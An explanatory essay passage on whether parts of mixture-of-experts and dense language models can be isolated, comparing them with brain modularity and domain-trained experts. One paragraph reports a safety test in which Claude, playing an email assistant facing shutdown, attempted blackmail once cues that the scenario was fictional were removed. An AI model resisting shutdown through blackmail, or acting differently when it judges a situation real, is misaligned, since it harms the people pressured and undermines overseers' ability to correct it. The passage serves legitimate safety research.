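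In both studies, the example texts strongly affected which parts appeared unimportant. When Zhou and colleagues used all eleven domains to choose which half of Qwen3's neurons to keep, its score on one programming benchmark fell from 87.2% to 0.6%. When they used five domains of free text instead, it scored 63.4%. DeepSeek-R1 solved no competition mathematics or coding problems after Dong and colleagues used general web text to choose which half of its experts to keep. A part that looks idle on one set of texts can be essential for another, so an engineer who observes only a sample of its use cannot show that it is safe to delete.

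### Too small or too widely used

The Java expert in Qwen3 does much less than a Java programming service would. It has about 4.7 million parameters, less than 0.02% of the model, and is one of 6,144 experts. Writing a program also involves understanding the request, planning the steps, doing arithmetic and closing brackets, and the expert's features in one layer cover little of that. The expert is more like a subroutine than a service, though a subroutine can usually run without the rest of the program.

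A label such as "Java development" describes many of the features an expert dominates, but it doesn't specify the correct output vector for a given input. The trigger and target words come closer to a specification, because a tester could check whether the expert still promotes "room" after "the elephant in the". But that would test only a few examples of what the expert already does, and wouldn't establish what it should do in new cases.

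Combining experts into a larger unit solves the problem of size, but the units for different domains can overlap. Half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, together with the shared layers, can do mathematics about as well as the whole model. But if three domains each need 128 of the 256 experts in a layer, they cannot all have separate sets, because they would need 384 experts in total. Changing or deleting the experts for one domain will then affect at least one of the others. In ordinary training, every expert is available to every task, so there is little pressure to concentrate what one task needs in a small group of experts that the other tasks can do without.

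## Specialized regions in the human brain and the modularity of mind

Neurologists were recording which abilities people lost after damage to part of the brain long before anyone deleted experts from a language model. The brain is a useful comparison because it also develops as a whole, yet some of its regions seem to have particular functions. Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether the mind has modules, and much of the debate is about how isolated a part must be to count as one.

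### Fodor's modules

The modern debate began with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the old theory that the mind consists of several kinds of mechanism and asked which of them are modules. The table gives his nine marks of a module, with examples mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
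|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs | Faces or colours, not vision in general |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input is present | English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | Its intermediate steps stay outside consciousness | People notice what a sentence means but not how they worked it out |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
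| Informational encapsulation | It cannot consult information held elsewhere in the mind | An illusion persists when the viewer knows better |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple and cheap to compute | "Dog", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuits | An area called V4 for colour |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage causes a specific loss | Some people lose only the ability to recognize faces |
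| Characteristic development | It matures on a typical schedule | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

A system does not need all nine marks to count as modular. Fodor treated modularity as a matter of degree, though he considered encapsulation perhaps the most important mark.

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared perception with reflexes. If a trusted friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. Perception is much more sophisticated than a blink, because the brain has to infer a scene from ambiguous signals, but Fodor argued that perception too is unaffected by most of what the person believes. His main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after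 the viewer has measured them.

Fodor described a module as a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use its current input and that database, but it lacks access to at least some of the information that other parts of the mind can use. This restriction, called encapsulation, also helps explain other features of modules. A system that uses less information can work faster, and one that has no access to a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. Fodor thought this helped animals survive, because an animal that saw what it hoped to see would soon die.

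Encapsulation is the mark of modularity closest to the test of limited information, but it is a weaker requirement. It restricts the background knowledge a module can use, but not the input it receives. A visual module could receive everything that reaches the eye, including the text of a confidential letter, and still be encapsulated.

Fodor concluded that parts of the mind are modular, but that the central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, are not. To decide whether a colleague is lying about a late train, for example, you might consider the weather, a strike you read about and how the colleague behaved last year. Any belief could be relevant, and you also have to judge how well each explanation fits with your beliefs as a whole. An encapsulated system cannot make such a judgement because it cannot access most of those beliefs.

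He found this discouraging for science. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that successful science needs subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do within the whole system, a requirement close to the use-alone test. If he was right, the abilities that matter most in a general assistant, such as planning and weighing evidence, are also the hardest to put in a separate part.

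### Whether perception is really encapsulated

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that even perception rarely fits Fodor's description, partly because the senses influence one another. Many people hear "da" when they watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the sound "ba" plays. A defender of modules can reply that a single speech module takes in both sight and sound. That reply is less convincing for another illusion, in which people shown one flash with two beeps report seeing two flashes, because there is no obvious single module for flashes and beeps.

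Context can also fill in missing sounds. In one experiment, a noise replaced the first sound of a word ending in "eel". Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence mentioned an axle and "peel" when it mentioned an orange. This suggests that the meaning of the rest of the sentence affected what they heard.

Fodor set three conditions for a counterexample. The information must come from outside the module's own database, it must change perception and not just a later judgement, and the effect must occur under normal conditions. He could object that a word with a missing sound is not a normal condition. Another well-known result fails the second condition. People who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one. The effect disappeared when researchers told them to judge only how far away the target looked, so the effort of throwing had probably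 changed their judgement and not their vision.

David Caplan of the Montreal Neurological Institute raised a different objection in a commentary published with Fodor's précis. Even if the process that works out a sentence's grammar had access to everything a person knows, it would look encapsulated, because almost none of that knowledge would help. The Müller-Lyer illusion is harder to explain this way, because the knowledge that the lines are equal is obviously relevant. Caplan's distinction still matters for safety, because a component that has access to information but no use for it on one task may use it on another, while a component that never receives the information cannot.

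Western adults are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults in many other societies, and hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. Years of visual experience in childhood may therefore shape a system that ignores what an adult has just learned by measuring the lines. The limits on what information the system can draw on would then apply when it is in use, but not while it is being trained.

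### Massive modularity

Other researchers extended the idea of modularity to the whole mind, including reasoning and planning. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that human ancestors faced recurring problems such as finding food and choosing mates. They reasoned that specialized mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection should have produced a mind like a Swiss Army knife, with a tool for each problem.

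Critics doubt that specialized mechanisms are always better than general ones. A few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialized programs might do as well. That alternative resembles one language model providing many services.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers made another argument, similar to Simon's parable of the watchmakers. A complex organism can evolve only in small steps, and evolution can improve one part without spoiling the others only if the parts can change separately. He concluded that a mind as complex as ours is probably modular throughout. But some biological parts can't change separately. The number of lungs, for instance, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. Similar constraints seem to prevent evolution from changing the size of one brain area independently of the others.

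Carruthers could defend massive modularity only by weakening Fodor's definition of a module, from a system that cannot use any information outside itself to one that cannot use all of it. Prinz replied that a system of the second kind is unencapsulated in Fodor's sense. Carruthers also dropped the requirements that a module have a narrow subject and its own brain circuits. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, he describes the mind as massively but by no means wholly modular.

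Barrett and Kurzban went further in *Modularity in cognition* (2006) by defining modules by functional specialization alone. On this definition, an expert that closes brackets would be a module if that is its function. The definition makes massive modularity easier to believe, but it drops most of the properties a safety researcher would want in a module, because a specialized part can have access to everything in the system.

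Even under the looser definition, each proposed module needs its own evidence. Woodward and Cowie complain that evolutionary psychologists often start from a problem our ancestors faced and propose a module that would solve it. They find the psychological evidence for such modules rarely compelling and say that researchers often leave out relevant evidence from neurobiology and genetics.

### The face area

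The best-known candidate for a specialized brain region is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues identified it in 1997 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, the area was significantly more active when people looked at faces than at common objects. In about half of the participants, it appeared only in the right hemisphere. Later studies, cited in *Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy*, found that it also responds more to faces than to strings of letters, animals without heads or the backs of human heads.

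These comparisons show a preference, much as subtracting an expert's use on general text from its use on mathematics does. A region that responds with a strength of 2 to faces and 1 to chairs stands out on a map of the difference, but it is still active when the person looks at a chair. The map cannot show whether that activity helps the person recognize the chair.

Stimulating the region with a weak electric current gives more direct evidence. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) studied a patient who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. When they stimulated the face area, the patient saw an illusory face on whatever object was in view, but the object looked the same. Stimulating a nearby region that responds strongly to colour produced rainbows instead. If the face area were also important for seeing objects, the current should have distorted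 how the objects looked.

Other patients gave less consistent reports. *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas* found that people rarely noticed stimulation of the face area, and none of them reported seeing a face. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, researchers stimulated 52 sites in the same part of the brain, 24 of them face-selective, while patients looked at a real face. Stimulating some of the selective sites made the face look distorted, and sham stimulation without current never did, but the researchers call these reports anecdotal. In another group of patients, only stimulation on the right side changed how faces looked, while stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced effects such as flashes of light. A region can therefore respond selectively to faces without clearly affecting whether the person sees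 one.

Stimulation can also briefly disable an ability, which is closer to the removal test. While a current ran through one electrode in the face area of the right hemisphere, one person could not tell famous faces from strangers' faces or match two pictures of the same face, but could do both normally at other times.

The face area works with other regions to process faces. Zhen, Fang and Liu (2013), in *The Hierarchical Brain Network for Face Recognition*, found 25 regions that respond more to faces than to objects. These regions fell into three groups, which probably deal with identity, general knowledge about the person and emotion. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that stimulating four face-selective regions in one patient made distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere, less selective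 for faces. A disturbance in one region therefore spreads to others, whereas limited authority requires disturbances to be contained.

After more than two decades, researchers still disagree about whether the fusiform face area is specialized for recognizing faces or for distinguishing between similar members of any familiar category. On the second view, the area responds to faces because almost everyone is an expert in them. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists studies that link greater selectivity in the area to expertise with cars, birds, chess and Digimon cartoon characters. If a birdwatcher with damage to the area can no longer tell a willow warbler from a chiffchaff, the loss is a side effect on the first view but an expected result on the second.

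### Language without thought, and thought without language

Language is a harder case for modularity than face recognition, because people use it to talk about everything. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have mapped a network of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds strongly when people read or hear sentences and much less when they read strings of made-up words. The same regions respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or listen to music without words.

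People with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, provide causal evidence. Some can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect or play chess. Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men whose aphasia had severely damaged their grammar. Such patients may not be able to tell "the dog chased the boy" from "the boy chased the dog", which differ only in word order. The three men could still subtract, which also depends on order, and work through calculations with brackets.

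This is one of the clearest cases in which people lose a major ability but keep others. It does not show that arithmetic can develop without language, because these men had learned arithmetic long before their strokes, probably with spoken explanations. It also provides little evidence about whether the language network could work by itself. To answer a question about a train timetable, a person needs that network to understand the question and other regions to find the answer.

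### What a double dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists have a standard argument for inferring separate mechanisms from such patients. It works in steps.

1. One patient can recognize objects but not faces. This is a single dissociation.
2. It does not show that faces have their own mechanism. Faces resemble one another more than chairs and cups do, so mild damage to one general mechanism might affect only the harder task.
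3. Another patient can recognize faces but not objects. The two patients together form a double dissociation.
4. Difficulty can no longer explain both cases, because neither task can be harder than the other in both directions. The tasks must depend at least partly on different things.

Some patients cannot recognize faces but can still recognize objects, and others show the reverse. Similarly, some people lose the ability to calculate after brain damage but speak normally, while others have impaired language but can still calculate.

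The conclusion in step 4 is weaker than it looks, because damage can impair one task and spare another even if every region contributes to both. Suppose that recognizing something requires at least 4 units of support. Region A gives 4 units to faces and 2 to objects, and region B gives 2 to faces and 4 to objects. Losing A would then impair only face recognition, and losing B would impair only object recognition.

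| Damage | Support for faces | Support for objects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | The patient recognizes both |
| Region A | 2 | 4 | The patient loses only faces |
| Region B | 4 | 2 | The patient loses only objects |

The result is a perfect double dissociation, even though the system has no face module or object module. Removing region A also leaves no spare support for objects, so slight damage elsewhere would now impair object recognition too. David Plaut found a similar pattern in the 1990s in simulated networks that learned to read. Damaging one set of connections impaired the reading of abstract words more, and damaging another impaired the reading of concrete words more, although the networks used both sets for all words.

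Dong and colleagues deleted either the mathematics-only or the coding-only experts from DeepSeek-R1 and found a partial double dissociation, in which each deletion lowered one of the two scores but not the other. As with the patients, this shows that the two abilities depend partly on different components. It doesn't show that either set of experts could do its job alone, or that the sets receive different information.

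### Reused regions and reorganized brains

Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues in his theory of neural reuse that most brain regions of any size contribute to tasks in several domains, and that tasks differ mainly in which combination of regions they use. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for a one-to-one match between brain regions and mental systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that researchers once considered dedicated to producing speech. It also plays a role in recognizing actions, putting them in order and imagining movements.

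Some of this apparent reuse may come from coarse measurement. People's brains differ in shape, so averaging scans from many people can blur two neighbouring regions into one that seems to serve many functions. When Fedorenko, Kanwisher and John Duncan looked at individual brains, they found that one part of Broca's area responded to language and an adjacent part responded to many kinds of difficult tasks. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in MoE models, where neurons that matter for different kinds of text can share an expert. In both cases, a part that looks general may contain smaller specialized parts. That would weaken the evidence for reuse, but it would not make it easier to remove Broca's area as a whole without harming other abilities.

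Recovery from early brain damage is harder to reconcile with fixed modules. An adult who loses the language regions of the left hemisphere usually has lasting aphasia, but a child who suffers similar damage around birth often learns to speak well, with the right hemisphere handling most language processing. The location of language in the brain is therefore somewhat flexible early in life, and much less so once the brain has matured.

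Fedorenko's group also studied a woman who had grown up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke very early in life. Her language network was in the right hemisphere. Her left frontal lobe was intact and responded to other demanding tasks, but it showed no reliable response to language. The frontal language regions on that side apparently needed input from the missing temporal regions to develop. This is only one case, but it suggests that a region's specialization can depend on what it is connected to while it learns, as an expert's does in a mixture-of-experts model.

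### Shared information and the comparison with experts

If much of the brain consists of specialized processes, they need some way to work together on the same problem. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is one account of how they do. It holds that many processes run in parallel outside consciousness and compete for access to a workspace with very limited capacity. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes, and according to the theory, this is what makes it conscious. If you smell smoke while reading, for example, the smell can displace the book from the workspace and become available to memory, planning, speech and movement at the same time. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later proposed that neurons with long-distance connections broadcast the information. The theory remains disputed as an account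 of consciousness.

In an MoE model, the residual stream also makes the output of one part available to many others, but components don't have to compete to add to it. The router only makes experts compete over which of them will run.

MoE models and brains both have specialized parts, but this is little evidence that the parts could work separately. The brain's face area depends on earlier visual regions for its input and on the rest of the brain to turn its activity into a name or a greeting, so it could not recognize faces if it were removed. It is also misleading to say that brains, like MoE models, use only some of their parts at a time. An expert that the router does not choose performs no computation, while a brain region that looks dark on a scan is usually still active and does not respond more in one condition than in the other.

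Under a literal reading of Fodor's definition, every expert is encapsulated, since it computes its output only from its input vector and its own parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the criterion becomes trivial if everything a system draws on counts as its input. An expert's input can already include information from the rest of the model, so encapsulation in this sense does little to limit the information the expert can use.

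Imaging does not reveal such boundaries in the brain either. A scan can show that a region responds more to faces, but not whether the person's beliefs about the face affected the response. To test encapsulation, researchers have to hold the input constant, change what the person knows and check whether the region's processing changes. Even then, attention or a later judgement may explain any difference. The equivalent experiment is much easier in a language model, where a researcher can change one fact early in a document and measure exactly how the output of any later component changes.

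## Specialized parts in networks that have no router

A dense network has no experts, but separate parts might still form during training. Jacobs and colleagues introduced experts to reduce interference between unrelated tasks, and a dense network could also reduce it by using different weights for different tasks. To test this, researchers have to first find the parts, because the architecture doesn't define them, and then try to separate them.

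### Finding the weights for one job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used a four-step method to find which weights (the parameters connecting units) a small network needs for a given function.

1. Train a network on a whole problem and freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a switch, which starts with a 90% chance of being on.
3. Train only the switches, on one piece of the problem, with a penalty that pushes them toward off.
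4. Delete every weight whose switch ends up off.

The remaining weights form a smaller network that can do that piece of the problem. Choosing which weights to delete is itself a kind of training, so the method might find a subnetwork that can do the job even though the full network never used it that way. To check for this, the researchers also inverted the switches, which deletes the subnetwork and keeps everything else.

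The researchers checked whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialization) and the same weights whenever it performs the same function (reuse). In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. When they kept only the weights for addition, a simple feed-forward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

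To test whether networks reuse weights, they trained networks to do two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. One set of weights could have handled both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the feed-forward network and for an LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps. Guessing would give 1%.

| Network | Weights kept | $a+b$ | $c+d$ |
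|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Those for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 |
| Feed-forward | All except those for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 |
| LSTM | Those for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 |
| LSTM | All except those for $a+b$ | 2 | 100 |

The LSTM passes the removal test almost perfectly for adding $a$ and $b$ but fails it for addition in general, because the network learned two separate adders and deleting one leaves the other. An engineer who wanted to remove a dangerous skill from such a network would have to find every copy.

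Csordás and colleagues suspected that networks fail to share weights because they have trouble moving information. To share an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each result to the right place, but ordinary weights change information as they move it. The networks also failed to reuse weights on a series of image tasks that each shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits differently. Relearning the first layer would have been enough for each new task, but the networks mostly used fresh weights until they began to run out of them.

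In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained it on all kinds of commands, then trained the switches on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, although other verbs appeared in combinations. The remaining network did badly on combinations with "jump". If the full network had used one general rule for "twice", training the switches on the other verbs should have preserved it.

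### Reuse in language models

The double-addition result depends on the two sums having separate inputs. A transformer applies the same feed-forward weights to every token, so it does not need another adder for a sum later in the text. Researchers have since found shared parts in language models. For example, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a case in grammar.

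*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) measured reuse more widely, in six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, it identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer. Two tasks in the same domain shared roughly 23% of these neurons (average Jaccard index 12.9%), while tasks in different domains shared about 6% (average index 3.0%).

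These networks therefore do reuse parts, but only partly. The reuse may also be weaker than it looks, because two functions can share a unit without sharing the weights that compute them, which is why Csordás and colleagues examined weights.

### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the test that neuroscientists use to locate the human language network. They gave 18 language models 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They recorded the residual stream vector after every layer and treated each entry in each layer's vector as a unit. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, so it has 131,072 units. The language-selective units were those whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences than for made-up words.

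In ten of the models, the researchers switched off between 0.125% and 1% of the units. Switching off even 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when 1% of its language units were switched off, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were switched off instead.

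Random deletion is a weak control, because it shows only that the chosen units matter more than typical ones, and they could matter for every task. The units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them cannot understand its instructions, so it cannot do any task posed in words. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, partly because they can receive a problem in a form other than words.

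The same approach was less successful for other abilities. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, and for social thought units by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Deleting the resulting units had the expected effect on mathematics in only three of ten models, and on questions about beliefs in only four. They tested each ability with one benchmark and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so they could not tell whether the units were absent or just harder to find.

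### Four domains in larger models

Han and colleagues had more success with reasoning, using a different way of choosing neurons. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and scored each neuron in the feed-forward blocks:

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i - z_i')\, g_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on the original problem, $z_i'$ is its activation on the altered one, and $g_i$ measures how strongly a small change in the activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and $g_i$ is 0.5, its score is 1. A neuron with an activation of 3 on both problems scores 0, even if the model needs it to recognize that the problem is an addition. The method can therefore miss neurons that many tasks share, which would make the domains look more separate than they are.

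The researchers took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the altered version of the second problem. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The same-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers that average to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain effects was not statistically significant.

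Replacing activations in this way also differs from removing neurons because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. The researchers tried removing neurons in Qwen2.5-32B by setting their activations to zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons from | Misleading values: same domain | Misleading values: other domains | Set to zero: same domain | Set to zero: other domains |
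|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Setting the neurons to zero does damage mostly within one domain, but the model keeps most of its ability there. Altering more neurons doesn't solve this, because it also damages the other domains. Giving misleading values to the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% caused a loss of 43 points in the same domain and nearly 17 in the others.

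Han and colleagues' language neurons are probably different from the ones AlKhamissi and colleagues found. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token of the prompt, where the model selects between words such as "is" and "are". Disturbing these neurons mostly produced grammatical errors and left the reasoning intact, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues' units, which distinguish sentences from made-up words, seem to be necessary for reading at all. Which units count as the language part of a model can therefore depend on how researchers look for them.

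The number of parts is partly the researchers' choice too. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of a model with 3 billion parameters into 10, 15 or 20 groups. A large programming group in the 10-group division split into several narrower ones in the 20-group division, including one for analysing and debugging code. The number also depends on statistical standards. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested six proposed groups of experts in Command A+, an MoE model, and only the group for Arabic passed both a check on a second collection of text and a strict threshold.

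Still, the wording probably does not explain the four domains. GPT-2, an early model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues think larger models separate the domains because this avoids interference, but they did not test this.

### A workspace inside Claude

Specialized parts have to exchange information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies how they do so in several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The evidence concerns the residual stream, which both dense and MoE models have, so it does not depend on whether Claude has a router.

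They began by asking which vectors in the middle of the model make it more likely to say a given word. A word can be relevant long before the model says it, so they measured effects on later tokens as well:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction describes how a small change in the first alters the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts leaves the effects that hold across contexts. Combined with the table that turns final vectors into words, $J_\ell$ gives one direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers use the term J-space for the combinations of a few such directions, usually up to 25.

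The J-space contains words that the model uses but does not write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. The researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

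Many operations can read the same direction. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, although each question requires different knowledge. Across 16 such operations, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved words that were weakly present in the J-space beforehand, especially numbers.

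The J-space accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream, but it had a disproportionately large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and then tried to substitute a different one. The substitute was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the part of the representation inside the J-space, compared with 5% when they changed the much larger part outside it.

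The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Claude because its weights are not public. However, the paper did change partly in response to questions from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, as they explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues found something like the workspace of global workspace theory, but they do not claim to have found isolated processors around it.

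### Why a workspace works against limited information

Every component can read the whole residual stream, and the J-space seems to spread some of the stream's contents especially widely. Feed-forward blocks amplified J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones in the middle layers, and certain attention components copied J-space directions from one token to others. This wide sharing is useful for general reasoning, but it is the opposite of what the test of limited information requires.

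In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model read the emails, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. After the researchers deleted the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 trials. The model's judgement about whether the situation was real had therefore influenced its later decision about what to do.

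Information can bypass the workspace, which has room for a few dozen words, so an engineer can't rely on it as a checkpoint for blocking private information. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Deleting a fact from the J-space can therefore stop the model from reporting it while other processes continue to use it.

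The task also affects what enters the J-space. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no line length appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered "46". Inspecting the J-space only while Claude continued the text would not have revealed that the line length was available for answering the question.

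### How far these parts pass the six tests

Only the small networks of Csordás and colleagues clearly pass the use-alone test. The weights for $a+b$ can add two numbers with the rest of the network deleted. Nobody in these studies ran a language model's reasoning neurons separately, and those neurons could not process a question on their own. The adder also has its own specification, since a tester could check its answer for all 10,000 pairs of numbers. A list of important neurons comes with a set of tasks but doesn't specify the correct output for each neuron.

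None of these researchers replaced a part with one from another network. The shuffled-digit experiment came closest, because it froze the weights for earlier tasks while the network learned new tasks, so a new part could not damage an old one. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the information passed between parts but leaves the parts unchanged.

None of the studies gives any part its own permissions, memory or computing budget. They do provide some evidence that whether a failure stays contained depends on which part fails. Losing a few formal-reasoning neurons barely affects grammar, but losing 1% of the language-selective units can leave a model unable to finish a familiar sentence.

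## Experts trained separately on different data

In most of the models described so far, training determined what each part would do, and researchers had to find out afterwards. A developer can instead choose the domains first and train each expert only on text from its own domain. This makes it clear where an expert's knowledge came from, and may allow different teams to train different experts.

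### One expert per domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) started with eight collections of mostly English text: news sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. They replaced every feed-forward block in a transformer with eight experts, one for each collection. During training, a document's source, rather than a trained router, determined which expert processed all its tokens in every layer, while the attention components and embeddings were trained on all eight collections. The models had between 512 million and 7 billion parameters in total, but each token used only one expert per layer, so training took about as much compute as training dense models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

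The largest model predicted court opinions, scientific papers and reviews better than a dense model did, but it was worse on web pages, news articles and Reddit comments, which have more in common with the other collections. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that strict domain labels are "too rigid". They kept the labels for training but let the model mix its experts in use, with weights from Bayes' rule:

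$$w_j = \frac{p_j\, L_j}{\sum_k p_k\, L_k}$$

Here $L_j$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text so far when it uses expert $j$, $p_j$ is that expert's starting weight, and $w_j$ is its weight for the next token. Suppose the model uses only the legal and medical experts, with equal starting weights. If the opening of a contract is three times as probable with the legal expert as with the medical one, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

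Mixing helped most on eight collections that the model had not seen in training, such as tweets and contracts. On these, the largest model's average perplexity was 21.1 with the best single expert for each collection and 17.0 with mixing. A dense model trained on equal amounts of each domain scored 17.1.

### Adding and removing a domain

To add a domain, the researchers copied the most relevant existing expert and trained the copy on the new text, with everything else frozen. This cannot erase anything the original model learned, because none of its parameters change. Adding experts for all eight new domains lowered the largest model's perplexity on them from 17.0 to 12.5.

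They removed a domain by switching off its expert. They tested this on the smallest model and compared the results with those of models retrained from scratch without the domain. The table gives perplexity on text from the removed domain, so higher numbers mean more complete removal.

| Text | All experts | Its expert removed | Retrained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
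| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing the legal expert should be compared with retraining the model without court opinions, because a model can predict much of an opinion from general English alone. Removal had most of the effect of retraining. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 kept most of its score when Dong and colleagues deleted its mathematics experts, although the two studies measured different things.

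Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing an expert may not remove everything the model learned from that domain, because the shared layers were trained on every collection. An average over a whole collection also can't show whether the model retains information about a particular court case.

### Separate models and a merged router

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) made each expert a complete language model, so the experts shared no layers. They trained a "seed" model on mixed text, copied it, and trained each copy on one domain with no communication between copies. In use, the system mixes the models' predictions with the same kind of Bayesian weights. With eight experts of 1.3 billion parameters, average perplexity over 16 domains was 14.6, compared with 15.6 for DEMix and 16.3 for a dense model.

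These experts pass the use-alone test, since each can read and write text by itself. Running several of them for every token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tried averaging their parameters into one model. A weighted average worked nearly as well as mixing the experts' predictions, but only if the experts had started from a partly trained seed model. Without such a seed, the averaged model's perplexity rose into the thousands.

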